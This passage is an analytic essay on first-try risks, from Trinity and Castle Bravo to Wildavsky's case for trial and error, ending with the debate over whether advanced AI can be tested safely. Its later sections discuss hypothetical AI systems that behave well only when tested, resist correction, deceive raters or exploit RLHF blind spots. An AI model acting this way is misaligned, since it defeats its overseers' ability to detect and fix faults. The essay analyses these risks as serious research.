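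The telescope's wide margins also allowed for other surprises. Engineers had predicted that the optics would shift by 14.6 nanometres when the telescope turned between its hottest and coldest positions. The actual shift was 18 nanometres, within the required limit of 54, and it took about two days instead of five or six. A tiny meteoroid did more damage to one mirror segment than engineers had expected from any single hit in five years, but the telescope still performed better than required.

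One successful deployment cannot show that the risk was small. Even if the release devices alone had created a 10% chance of failure, Webb would probably still have worked.

### Trinity and the atmosphere

Before the first nuclear explosion, physicists had to rule out a failure that would have left nobody alive to try again. During the wartime bomb project, Edward Teller's calculations suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might start runaway fusion in the air. He took the problem to Hans Bethe and other physicists, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

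Such a reaction could spread only if fusing nitrogen nuclei released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. If G is the rate of gain at a given temperature and L is the rate of loss, the safety factor is

S = L / G,

and the reaction dies out as long as S stays above 1.

Emil Konopinski calculated that a nuclear reaction in the atmosphere would die out, and further work by Bethe and Teller supported him before the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than they had reason to believe, and the energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, fell as the temperature rose, to a low of about 1.6. At that point,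 the reaction would have had to run about 60% faster than the already exaggerated rate to sustain itself.

The margin was lowest, at 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees, very roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. According to the passage of the 1946 report in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, no bomb then under consideration could reach that temperature, and electrons would lose still more energy to light, which widened the margin further. The margin for Trinity was therefore much larger than 1.6. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still wanted more research, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

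The physicists didn't need to predict the bomb's power accurately to conclude that it wouldn't ignite the air. In a betting pool at Los Alamos, their guesses ranged from zero to 45 kilotons, and the bomb released between 20 and 25. Even 45 kilotons would have been far too little to ignite the air.

As with the particle colliders, survival is no evidence that the physicists were right, so the case has to rest on the calculation itself.

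### Castle Bravo

Castle Bravo exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, less than nine years after Trinity. The explosion was much larger than predicted because the bomb's designers, from Los Alamos, had made a mistake about lithium. The fuel was made of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium, another form of hydrogen, fuses easily with deuterium. The rest of the lithium was lithium-7, which the designers wrongly treated as inert.

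Lithium-7 was not inert in a bomb, because a fast enough neutron splits it into helium and tritium and leaves a neutron free to react again. The explosion therefore had much more tritium to fuse than the designers had expected, and the extra fusion released neutrons that split more of the uranium around the fuel.

Officials had drawn the danger zone for a smaller explosion. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the zone suffered radiation sickness, as did people on Rongelap, an atoll downwind. The programme continued, and five weeks later another bomb in the series, Koon, released only about a tenth of the expected energy.

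Bravo's yield of 15 megatons was 2.5 times the middle of the predicted range, an error larger than the smallest safety factor in the ignition calculation. Bravo's designers were estimating the most likely yield, so leaving out any important reaction made their answer wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues were instead checking whether ignition was possible even under assumptions that favoured it, so an overlooked reaction would have overturned their conclusion only if it had been strong enough to eliminate the whole safety margin. Bravo shows that such an oversight can be large, but the air around Trinity was also far too cool for the smallest margin to apply.

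### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments. Bacteria multiply, so nobody could have recalled a dangerous strain once it had escaped and spread.

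About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched the containment to the estimated danger, but that the most dangerous experiments should not yet go ahead. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules in 1976. The rules set four levels of containment, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to work in sealed cabinets behind airlocks.

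For riskier experiments, the rules also required bacteria weakened so that no more than about 1 in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. One approved strain needed nutrients not available in the gut, and bile killed it. For an accident to happen, both the physical containment and these biological safeguards would have had to fail.

The estimates of danger were mostly guesses, so researchers tested them. In a high-containment laboratory, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed its rules in stages and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

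The biologists had looked for the harm in conditions where they could contain it before they relaxed their precautions. When NASA stopped test-firing Shuttle engines after pin repairs, its only evidence that this was safe was that nothing had gone wrong yet.

Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to these experiments. That could mean the precautions worked or that there was little to guard against. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later came to think the alarm had been unnecessary. If he was right, Asilomar is weak evidence that containment prevents disasters. It is better evidence that scientists can begin with strict limits and loosen them as they learn, though this delays their work by a few years.

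### Four points of comparison

The cases differ in how well people understood the science, whether they could run realistic tests with less at stake, how much error they could absorb, and how much time they had.

| Project | Known science | Lower-stakes tests | Margin for error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Good | Flights without crews, then without landings | Backups for most systems | Eight years, with a deadline |
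| Webb | Good | Parts and models, never the whole in space conditions | Wide for performance, narrow for release devices | Over 20 years, with pauses possible during deployment |
| Trinity (ignition) | Good enough to set a limit | None | Very wide | About three years before the test, none after |
| Castle Bravo | One major reaction missing | An earlier bomb with different fuel | Too narrow for the real yield | None once the bomb went off |
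| Recombinant DNA | Poor at first | Contained experiments with weakened bacteria | Several barriers | Years, with a voluntary pause |

The successful projects show that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The Trinity physicists had no test of ignition to learn from, so they relied on a calculation with a wide margin. The biologists knew little at the start, and relied on containment and patience while they learned more.

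Well-understood science does not guarantee that a project will work the first time. Mars Observer used familiar propellants and had eleven months in flight, but nobody had tested its valves for such a long, cold journey. Time helps only if people use it to find faults and, once the system is on its way, can still make changes.

Every success in the table had some margin for error, and much of the damage at Bikini happened because there wasn't one. An engineer needs some idea of how wrong the estimate might be to size a margin properly. The Trinity physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost. Bravo's designers also had a range for the yield, but the actual yield was nearly twice its upper end.

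### The projects people remember

Five hand-picked historical cases cannot show how often such projects succeed. People write books and official lessons about famous successes, and the managers of those projects have an incentive to credit their own methods. NASA, for instance, named reliable spacecraft, well-planned flights and well-trained crews as basic ingredients of Apollo's success, but many failed programmes also tried to have all three.

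The Soviet Union's N1 Moon rocket is a better comparison because it was a rival with the same goal. It launched four times between 1969 and 1972, and every flight failed while the first stage was firing. The Saturn V flew 13 times and was never lost during launch. Soviet engineers had never fired the N1's complete 30-engine first stage on the ground, whereas NASA test-fired each Saturn V stage before flight. This supports the view that realistic tests made a difference, although the Soviet programme also had less money and started later.

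The Hubble Space Telescope, Webb's predecessor, reached orbit in 1990 with its main mirror polished to the wrong shape. Its makers had relied on a measuring instrument with a misplaced lens and dismissed simpler tests that revealed the error. Astronauts were able to fit correcting optics in 1993 because Hubble orbits close to Earth. At Webb's distance, the mistake would have been permanent. Hubble's builders were also skilled and well funded, but a list of space telescopes that had to work the first time includes Webb and leaves out Hubble.

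### Systems that could not resist correction

People who worry about advanced AI also object that none of these systems could work against its builders. A sunshield cable behaves the same way whether or not engineers are watching, and it doesn't try to get around their fixes. If an AI system could recognise a test and behave well only during it, passing more tests would be much less reassuring. Extra time might also help the system as much as the people trying to control it.

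The objection is right about rockets and telescopes, but less clearly right about bacteria, because they evolve. A weakened bacterium that mutates back to full strength has an advantage over its neighbours. The biologists planned for this by giving the bacteria several defects. If two defects each reverse independently in 1 cell in 10 million, both reverse in only 1 cell in 100 trillion. This protection depends on mutations being random, so it would be much weaker against an opponent that could study the defects and plan a way around them all.

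## The case for trial and error, and what irreversible failure does to it

Apollo, the Webb telescope and the first gene-splicing experiments succeeded partly because people put great effort into preventing errors. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought modern societies put too much effort into prevention and became less safe as a result. He developed the argument from the late 1970s, in disputes over nuclear power, chemicals and biotechnology.

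### Why Wildavsky wanted trials to go ahead

Wildavsky (1979) argued that the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 did not refute his view, although it appeared to. He made this argument in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated a few days after the accident. He objected to a rule he summed up as no trials without guarantees against error. Nobody can be certain how something new will turn out, so the rule would forbid everything new, and he thought it would have stopped the steam engine. He agreed that first models are rarely reliable, but argued that experience removes their faults, so a society that allows fewer trials is left with more uncorrected errors.

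Banning something new also leaves in place any danger it would have reduced. In a broadcast interview, Social Thought's *Aaron Wildavsky*, Wildavsky gave the example of drinking water. Chlorine reacts in water to form chloroform, which he called a very weak carcinogen, but people who drink untreated water get other diseases. A regulator who insisted on proof that chlorine was harmless would have spared people a small risk of cancer but left them exposed to typhoid.

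Trying to foresee every danger is expensive too. Wildavsky said in the interview that he had looked for important developments in his lifetime that someone had predicted and found none. That is too harsh, since the physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons in the 1930s, but few people at the time could have told his forecast from the many that proved wrong. Wildavsky concluded that many precautions use up wealth guarding against things that never happen, leaving less for responding to things that do. In an article for Econlib, he pointed out that people in rich industrial countries are on average far healthier than people in poor ones.

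In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky called the two strategies *anticipation*, which means preventing harm before it occurs, and *resilience*, which means learning from harm how to recover and do better. A review of the book, Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, describes a resilient society as one in which very many people make small forays into the unknown. Some of them are harmed, and everyone else learns where the danger is. Wildavsky called this the rule of sacrifice, meaning that the whole stays safe because its parts take risks.

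Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, accepted that taking some risks now can bring more safety later, but thought Wildavsky went too far. Wildavsky reasoned that society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep appearing, so the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that many "new" hazards are ones scientists have only just discovered, and that part of the improvement came from governments monitoring public health, which is a kind of anticipation. Wildavsky's reasoning also has a gap for the largest harms, because a society that suffered an unrecoverable failure would not survive to record it.

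Short also complained that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms without asking who received which. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, raise a similar problem for safety engineers. Society is resilient to bridge collapses because it can rebuild the bridge, but that doesn't justify accepting a bridge that is likely to fall down, since the error is final for the people on it.

### The exceptions he allowed

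Wildavsky saw limits to learning by error. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already considered a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. Such a society would have to anticipate difficulties from which it could not recover. But they warned that people can imagine a potentially limitless number of disasters, so a society can exhaust itself preparing for them.

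In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky suggested guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils, and dealing with the others if they arose. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can cope when one of them fails.

Elsewhere he made the exception depend on knowledge. In the interview he accepted prevention when people know what will happen, how and when, and have a remedy that does no more harm than the problem. According to Short, the book likewise favors resilience unless people can predict a change well and know what to do about it.

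The two versions of the exception conflict when a new technology might do unrecoverable harm in ways nobody understands well. The possible severity is a reason to anticipate, while the lack of knowledge is, by Wildavsky's later test, a reason to go ahead. Critics of releasing genetically engineered organisms, for example, said that trouble was unlikely but could be serious. Wildavsky answered that nothing of the sort had ever happened, that the benefits for medicine and farming were large and close, and that people who could not face such a risk might as well spend their lives in bed.

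Farmers have since grown engineered crops on a very large scale without the disaster that critics feared, which supports his judgement of those organisms. But his reason, that no such disaster had happened before, would apply equally to any unprecedented catastrophe until it happened.

He also called the risk "remote" without saying how remote it needed to be. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states the usual safety rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can ignore it. If concern should be proportional to probability times loss, a failure that would kill a million times as many people deserves the same concern if it is a million times less likely.

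Wildavsky's account of resilience implies a limit to his argument for going ahead. Short quotes him as saying that people must sample the unknown "in small doses", and the rule of sacrifice works only if the whole survives the failure of one part. His argument no longer applies when the unknown can't be sampled in small doses, or when one part's failure can bring down everything else.

### Changes that people can reverse

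The philosopher Karl Popper had made a similar case about politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which reformers change one institution at a time, compare the results with what they expected, and correct their mistakes. A new health insurance scheme can go wrong without doing great damage. A government that tries to remake all of society changes so much at once that nobody can tell which change caused which result. It also has a strong motive to silence the complaints that would reveal its errors.

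Small changes therefore help in two ways: they limit the damage and make causes easier to trace. The second advantage matters even if a large change would do no lasting harm. But Popper's method works only if the change can be divided into small steps and there is time to try them before the problem must be solved.

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people could easily change it but do not know its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, it is often too deeply embedded in society and the economy to control easily. Collingridge thought better prediction would not solve this, and advised people to prefer decisions they can reverse, correct or adapt later. He listed long lead times and large scale among the features that make a technology inflexible.

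In an invented example of why lead time matters, a company starts building one power station a year, all with a design fault that appears after three years of running. By the time it finds the fault, the company will have started four more stations if each takes a year to build, or thirteen more if each takes ten.

Collingridge's advice offers a middle course between banning a technology and letting it spread freely. Given two technologies that do the same job, a government can favour the one that would be cheaper to abandon. But withdrawing a technology may not undo its harm. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Engineers could design cars to run without lead, but nobody could reverse its effects on the children who had already breathed it in. Being able to correct a technology reduces the number of people it harms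 only if someone notices the harm early.

### Errors that appear too late or affect everyone

In the 1980s Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse studied why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They agreed with other students of decision-making that people need trial and error to deal with complex problems. But Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, named four features of environmental hazards that make the method work badly:

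- A single trial can affect a very large area, or the whole planet.
- The harm can be partly or wholly irreversible, as when a species dies out.
- Evidence of the harm can take decades to appear.
- There are too many possible hazards to watch, with more than 60,000 chemicals then in commercial use in the United States.

The longer an error takes to discover, the larger it becomes. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. If use of a product doubles every five years, it will be 32 times as high after 25 years.

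Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators took precautions against the worst outcomes, sometimes assumed the worst when they were uncertain, and tested for dangers instead of waiting to learn about them from experience. These methods combine anticipation with learning. Morone and Woodhouse had expected to find that the regulators had done their job badly. They accepted that luck might explain part of the good record, and that some harm might not have shown up yet.

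Damage to the ozone layer had three of the four features. In 1974 two chemists warned, based on theory, that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned the gases from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which the models had not predicted. Two years later governments agreed to cut production of the gases, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. People learned how serious the problem was only by observing the damage.

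That worked because the damage grew slowly and could heal. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the ozone chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that manufacturers could have chosen gases containing bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently. In his view, the world could have had an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

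### What smaller failures can teach

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) rejected trial and error for the most extreme hazards, because existential risks leave "no opportunity to learn from errors". People have to foresee new kinds of threat and be willing to pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong, rather than wait to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it.

Bostrom's argument is right about the catastrophe itself, but people may still learn from smaller failures beforehand. He says in a footnote that impacts by smaller meteors help scientists estimate the chance of one large enough to destroy a species, but adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

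Meteors are a favourable case because small and large ones obey the same physics, and small ones are common. Even a process with a sharp threshold can give warning on the safe side. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each neutron in the pile led on average to k others. While k is below 1, one added neutron produces a total of

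1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons, counting itself, before the reaction dies out. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. By measuring neutrons as the pile grew, the team could predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining before they added it.

Fermi's team knew which quantity to measure and had a theory connecting it to the danger. The designers of Castle Bravo had also tested a smaller hydrogen bomb first, but it used a different fuel, so the test could not reveal their mistake about lithium. People can learn about a large failure from small ones when the same process causes both and someone recognises what they are seeing.

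Simple arithmetic shows how much this can achieve. Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Faults that first show up in some survivable way account for four fifths of that risk, and the builders fix 90% of the faults they see. The remaining chance is

10% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2.8%.

Learning from small failures has removed more than two thirds of the risk. But even if the builders fixed every fault they saw, a 2% risk would remain, and more small trials would not reduce it. Bostrom's claim holds for that 2%. This share varies by technology and is hard to estimate in advance because the faults behind it have never appeared.

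To reduce that last part of the risk, people have to rely on calculation, wide safety margins or a decision not to go ahead. Wildavsky wrote that "if experience is unsafe, only theory is left". He meant this as a warning, because the evils that are possible in theory are endless. The physicists before Trinity had a narrower task, because they were checking one reaction whose physics they understood fairly well.

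Anticipation and resilience can also work together. Baum (2015) compared risk analysis with resilience in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* and found them about equally suitable for such threats. For example, a shelter stocked with food would help survivors of several disasters, even if no one had predicted which one would happen.

### The chance of surviving every trial

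When any failure ends the series, people need an unbroken run of successes. The chance of getting through n trials is

S(n) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where each p is the chance that the trial fails, given that all the earlier ones succeeded. NASA's estimates for a new rocket that has not yet failed start at 0.134 on the first flight and fall to about 0.015 on the tenth. Multiplying the ten chances of success gives a 65% chance of ten successes in a row. A rocket that has already made ten successful flights, and whose risk then stays at 0.013, has about an 88% chance of completing ten more.

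The gap between 65% and 88% shows how much safe practice can help. Suppose 100 new rockets each have to make ten flights on which failure would be irreversible. About 35 of them will fail. If each rocket can first make ten practice flights on which failure would be recoverable, about 35 builders will discover a fault during practice. The other 65 rockets go on to the ten critical flights, and about 8 of them fail. Practice helps the 35 only if their builders repair the rockets or give up, rather than sending them on unchanged.

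Over a very long series, even small risks add up. By the approximation behind the 3/n rule, the chance of surviving a series of small risks is roughly

S ≈ e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)).

If the failure probabilities add up to a finite total, and no trial is certain to fail, there is some chance of surviving forever. If the total grows without limit, eventual failure is certain.

| Failure probability | Survive 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials | Forever |
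|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Follows NASA's pattern indefinitely | 65% | 47% | 33% | 0 |
| Starts at 13.4% and halves each time | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |

A risk that keeps falling can still add up to certain failure if it falls too slowly. In the second row the risk is roughly proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. NASA's estimates were not meant to cover a thousand flights, but the standard models of reliability growth have the same property. On Duane's curve, with the slopes typical of industry, the expected number of failures grows without limit even though the failure rate falls. The curve also does not apply if the first failure rules out further trials.

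People can keep the total finite by making the risk fall faster or by taking only a limited number of risks. Ten trials at 1% each leave about a 90% chance of survival, however long the future lasts, if nobody takes any more. Accumulated risk also matters over finite periods. A risk of one in a thousand per year leaves only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

This reverses part of Wildavsky's advice. Extra trials improve the average result when people can recover from failure, because each one is another chance to learn. But if a failure would be final, each trial adds to the total risk and is worth running only if it reduces later risks by more than it adds.

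### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it when better information may still arrive. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can fully restore a wilderness after building on it. Arrow and Fisher showed that an irreversible project should therefore face a stricter test than a positive expected benefit, even if the people deciding don't dislike risk. The advantage of keeping the choice open is a form of *option value*.

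Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 500. Delaying it for further study means a loss of 10. If the study shows that the technology would cause the irreversible loss, people cancel it and get nothing.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait, and detect every bad case | 0.9 × 100 − 10 | 80 |
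| Wait, and detect half the bad cases | 0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 − 10 | 55 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 − 10 | 30 |

Acting now has a positive expected value, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would approve it. Yet waiting is better if the study can detect more than a fifth of the bad cases. In general, waiting is worth it when

(chance of a bad case) × (loss) × (share detected) > cost of delay.

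The result depends on the loss being irreversible. If people could withdraw the technology after losing only 50, acting now would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85, which is better than waiting even for perfect information. In that case, Wildavsky is right to prefer going ahead.

False alarms reduce the value of waiting. If the study detects half the bad cases but also leads people to cancel a tenth of the good ones, the value of waiting drops from 55 to 46. If they cancel a fifth of the good ones, it drops to 37, and acting now is better. When Wildavsky complains about precautions against imaginary dangers, he is claiming that such false alarms are common.

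If the possible loss is larger, delaying to study the technology can still leave a negative expected value. With a loss of 5,000 instead of 500 in the bad case, acting now has an expected value of −410. Waiting for a study that detects half the bad cases, then going ahead with everything it clears, has an expected value of −170. Abandoning the technology, which has a value of 0, would be better than either option unless people could find a much better test.

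Waiting does not by itself produce information about a technology's risks. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, declined to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence that it was safe. Late the following year, doctors in other countries linked it to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States. The delay helped because patients elsewhere were already taking the drug. If every country had waited, the warning would have had to come from better tests. If a technology's failure would affect the whole world, no country can safely wait to learn from another's mistake.

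A small trial may help even where study teaches nothing. In the example, a trial at one twentieth of full scale would lose 25 in a bad case, or 2.5 on average. If it exposed every bad case and took as long as the study, its value would be 90 − 2.5 − 10 = 77.5, compared with 30 for waiting and learning nothing. This is the case for staged deployment, but it holds only if the small trial is enough like full-scale deployment.

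### When delay is irreversible too

The strongest objection to waiting is that it can also cause irreversible losses. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky quoted the social scientist Herbert Simon's remark that inaction is also action. When patients die before a treatment reaches them, the loss is as irreversible as when a bad treatment kills them. Delay can also make a later attempt harder, as ESA found when some parts for the replacement Cluster satellites were no longer on sale.

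A delay that nobody could end, unlike a ten-year pause, could even amount to an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) counts permanent stagnation as one such catastrophe, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the most that technology could achieve. Bostrom's rule of thumb was to maximise the chance of avoiding any existential catastrophe. Since that includes stagnation as well as extinction, the rule does not favour banning everything dangerous. However, Bostrom thought a lasting plateau was less imminent than some other threats because technology was changing so quickly.

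An invented example shows how to compare the two dangers. A technology has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if people use it today, and research halves that chance every five years. Until people use it, other dangers that it would remove carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of coming through safely after waiting t years is

0.999^t × (1 − 0.1 × 2^(−t/5)).

Acting at once gives a 90% chance. Waiting about 19 years is the best choice and raises the chance to 97%, but if research achieves nothing, the same wait lowers it to 88%. If the other dangers carry a risk of 2% a year instead of 0.1%, acting at once is best, because even at the start, a year of research removes less risk than a year of waiting adds.

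The decision therefore depends on how fast waiting reduces the risk of the technology and how dangerous the world is without it. Natural hazards give little reason to hurry. Humans have survived them for roughly 300,000 years, which by the 3/n rule suggests a risk of extinction below about 1 in 100,000 per year, or 0.02% over 20 years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only a species that survived could observe such a record, but Bostrom notes that scientific models of asteroids and similar hazards also give very low figures. An argument for speed based on survival would need evidence that the technology would reduce man-made dangers.

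People may agree on these probabilities and still disagree about delay, because they value the future differently. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that someone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Most of the lives in that calculation belong to people who do not yet exist. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would accept a far shorter delay, because most of those people will die within a century and would miss the benefits.

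Collingridge's advice also applies to the delay itself. A pause that expires on a fixed date unless renewed is easier to correct than a permanent ban, particularly if researchers can keep working on safety in the meantime. But the pause loses much of its value if rivals would use it to go ahead, because the dangerous trial still happens, possibly under less careful people.

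## The dispute over first tries in advanced AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think nobody will be able to test superintelligence a little at a time. By superintelligence they mean AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI able to overpower humanity has to be safe the first time anyone runs it, because otherwise nobody will be left to correct the mistake. They expect that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction, and they want governments to halt large-scale AI development worldwide.

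Other researchers who fear an AI takeover consider them far too confident. Most of these critics accept that some attempt may be critical, but disagree about how much people can learn before it.

### Why tests on weaker systems might not be enough

Developers train an AI system instead of writing out its behaviour, so they can't simply insert the aims they want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system trained to be good at many things to end up with aims its developers did not intend. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system has more power and nobody is around to switch it off. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a defence of their book, argues that this reasoning holds even if AI improves slowly.

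A system too weak to overpower humanity has little to gain by trying, so if it reasons well, it will behave well whatever its aims are. People can safely experiment only on systems that weak. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to judge whether they can be trusted with a billion. The borrower may repay the ten because stealing so little isn't worth the trouble.

Yudkowsky set out the problem at length on 4 May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. One of his main examples is Mars Observer, a probe NASA lost even though its engineers had flown earlier probes, run tests on the ground, planned for years and understood the relevant physics almost perfectly. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are in a much worse position because they understand the inside of their models far less well than NASA understood space. He also expects conditions to change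 more between a harmless AI and one that could kill everyone than between a test chamber and a flight to Mars.

Mars Observer supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. No test on Earth would have exactly reproduced eleven months of leakage in zero gravity, as he says, but the valve tests after the loss suggest that engineers might have found the weakness earlier if they had looked. The example is good evidence that capable people with sound physics can miss a fatal fault. It is little help in estimating how often they do, since the Webb telescope worked the first time.

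For Yudkowsky, the faulty update that cut off contact with the Viking 1 lander also shows that a plan to correct a system later works only while the system still accepts corrections. An AI company may likewise intend to fix its model after release, but if the fault makes the model resist being fixed, the company still has only one attempt.

Critics often answer that developers get many attempts, because they run their systems millions of times. Yudkowsky replies that a project can contain thousands of repeatable attempts and still be a single attempt as a whole. His example is the Maginot Line, the border fortifications that France began building in 1929. French commanders estimated that an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through too quickly for them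 to respond. France could recover from losing many skirmishes, but once it had lost the campaign it could not go back and fortify the forest.

Germany also had only one attempt at that campaign, though, and succeeded, so having one attempt doesn't by itself make failure likely.

### When people cannot see what to fix

Developers can also fail to learn from a long series of trials that everyone survives. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives the example of a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. They can earn the money by fixing faults or by making the program fail silently. The dashboard looks better every month while customers run into more and more faults that nobody is tracking.

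Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks a standard way of training chatbots has the same defect. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This corrects the faults that raters notice, but it also favours answers whose faults they overlook, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

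Sometimes a fault is in plain view, but nobody knows it matters. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The design works perfectly and spreads around the world before anyone thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have answered truthfully, but no amount of testing how well the generator produced power would have led anyone to ask.

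Asking the AI for warnings helps only if people can judge them. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the enemy is performing a ritual to see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which adviser is right, and would have to follow a stranger's recipe for explosives to find out.

The Comet's misleading fatigue test and the played-down close calls with nuclear weapons give this argument some support. Wentworth concludes that AI safety researchers should concentrate on situations where iteration fails, since people will probably survive the others. That is a sensible way to choose research topics, but it doesn't show how often iteration fails.

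*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks whether a very careful team could still manage. It imagines an AI roughly equivalent to a thousand very clever people, already fairly obedient and under heavy monitoring, whose developers try to make it fully willing to accept correction. The essay puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception or hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what the developers want. If these dangers are independent, the chance of success is

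0.75 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 11%.

The figures are guesses, and the essay uses them only to argue that such a project would probably, but not certainly, fail. If the same weakness causes more than one of the dangers, the chance of success would be higher than 11%.

A commenter on the essay objects that training can reward a model for *reporting* that it has searched its own reasoning for bad intentions, but can't directly reward the search. The essay's author answers that teachers can't see algebra inside a student's head either, but can still get evidence of it by asking a varied set of hard questions. Such a test works well for skills, because a student who knows no algebra can't pass it unaided, but less well for motives, because a system with bad aims may know which answers the examiner wants.

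### Learning something and learning enough

In 2022, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, drew a distinction that has been central to much of the later debate. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he complained that Yudkowsky often conflated two claims. Christiano accepted the first, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejected the second, that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, because he expected ordinary research, with plenty of trial and error, to teach people a lot.

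In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky denies that he wants people to rely on theory and ignore earlier AIs. He says NASA's experience helped Mars Observer, which would have failed sooner without it, but not enough to save it. A commenter on the essay defends him with the analogy of a painter who wonders whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Telling the painter that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer the question.

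Other commenters thought this left the main question open. The researcher Sam Marks, who had criticised Yudkowsky in 2022 for downplaying trial and error, restated his own view in the discussion. He thinks each level of AI capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work done with weaker AIs can reduce that chance substantially. How much this work helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time and how similar those systems are to the next ones. In his view, the process ends either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can manage the remaining risks.

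People have to get through every trial without a failure, just as a new rocket might have to get through ten flights, but with advanced AI the risk at each trial depends on what they did in the earlier ones. Neither he nor Yudkowsky gave numbers for these risks.

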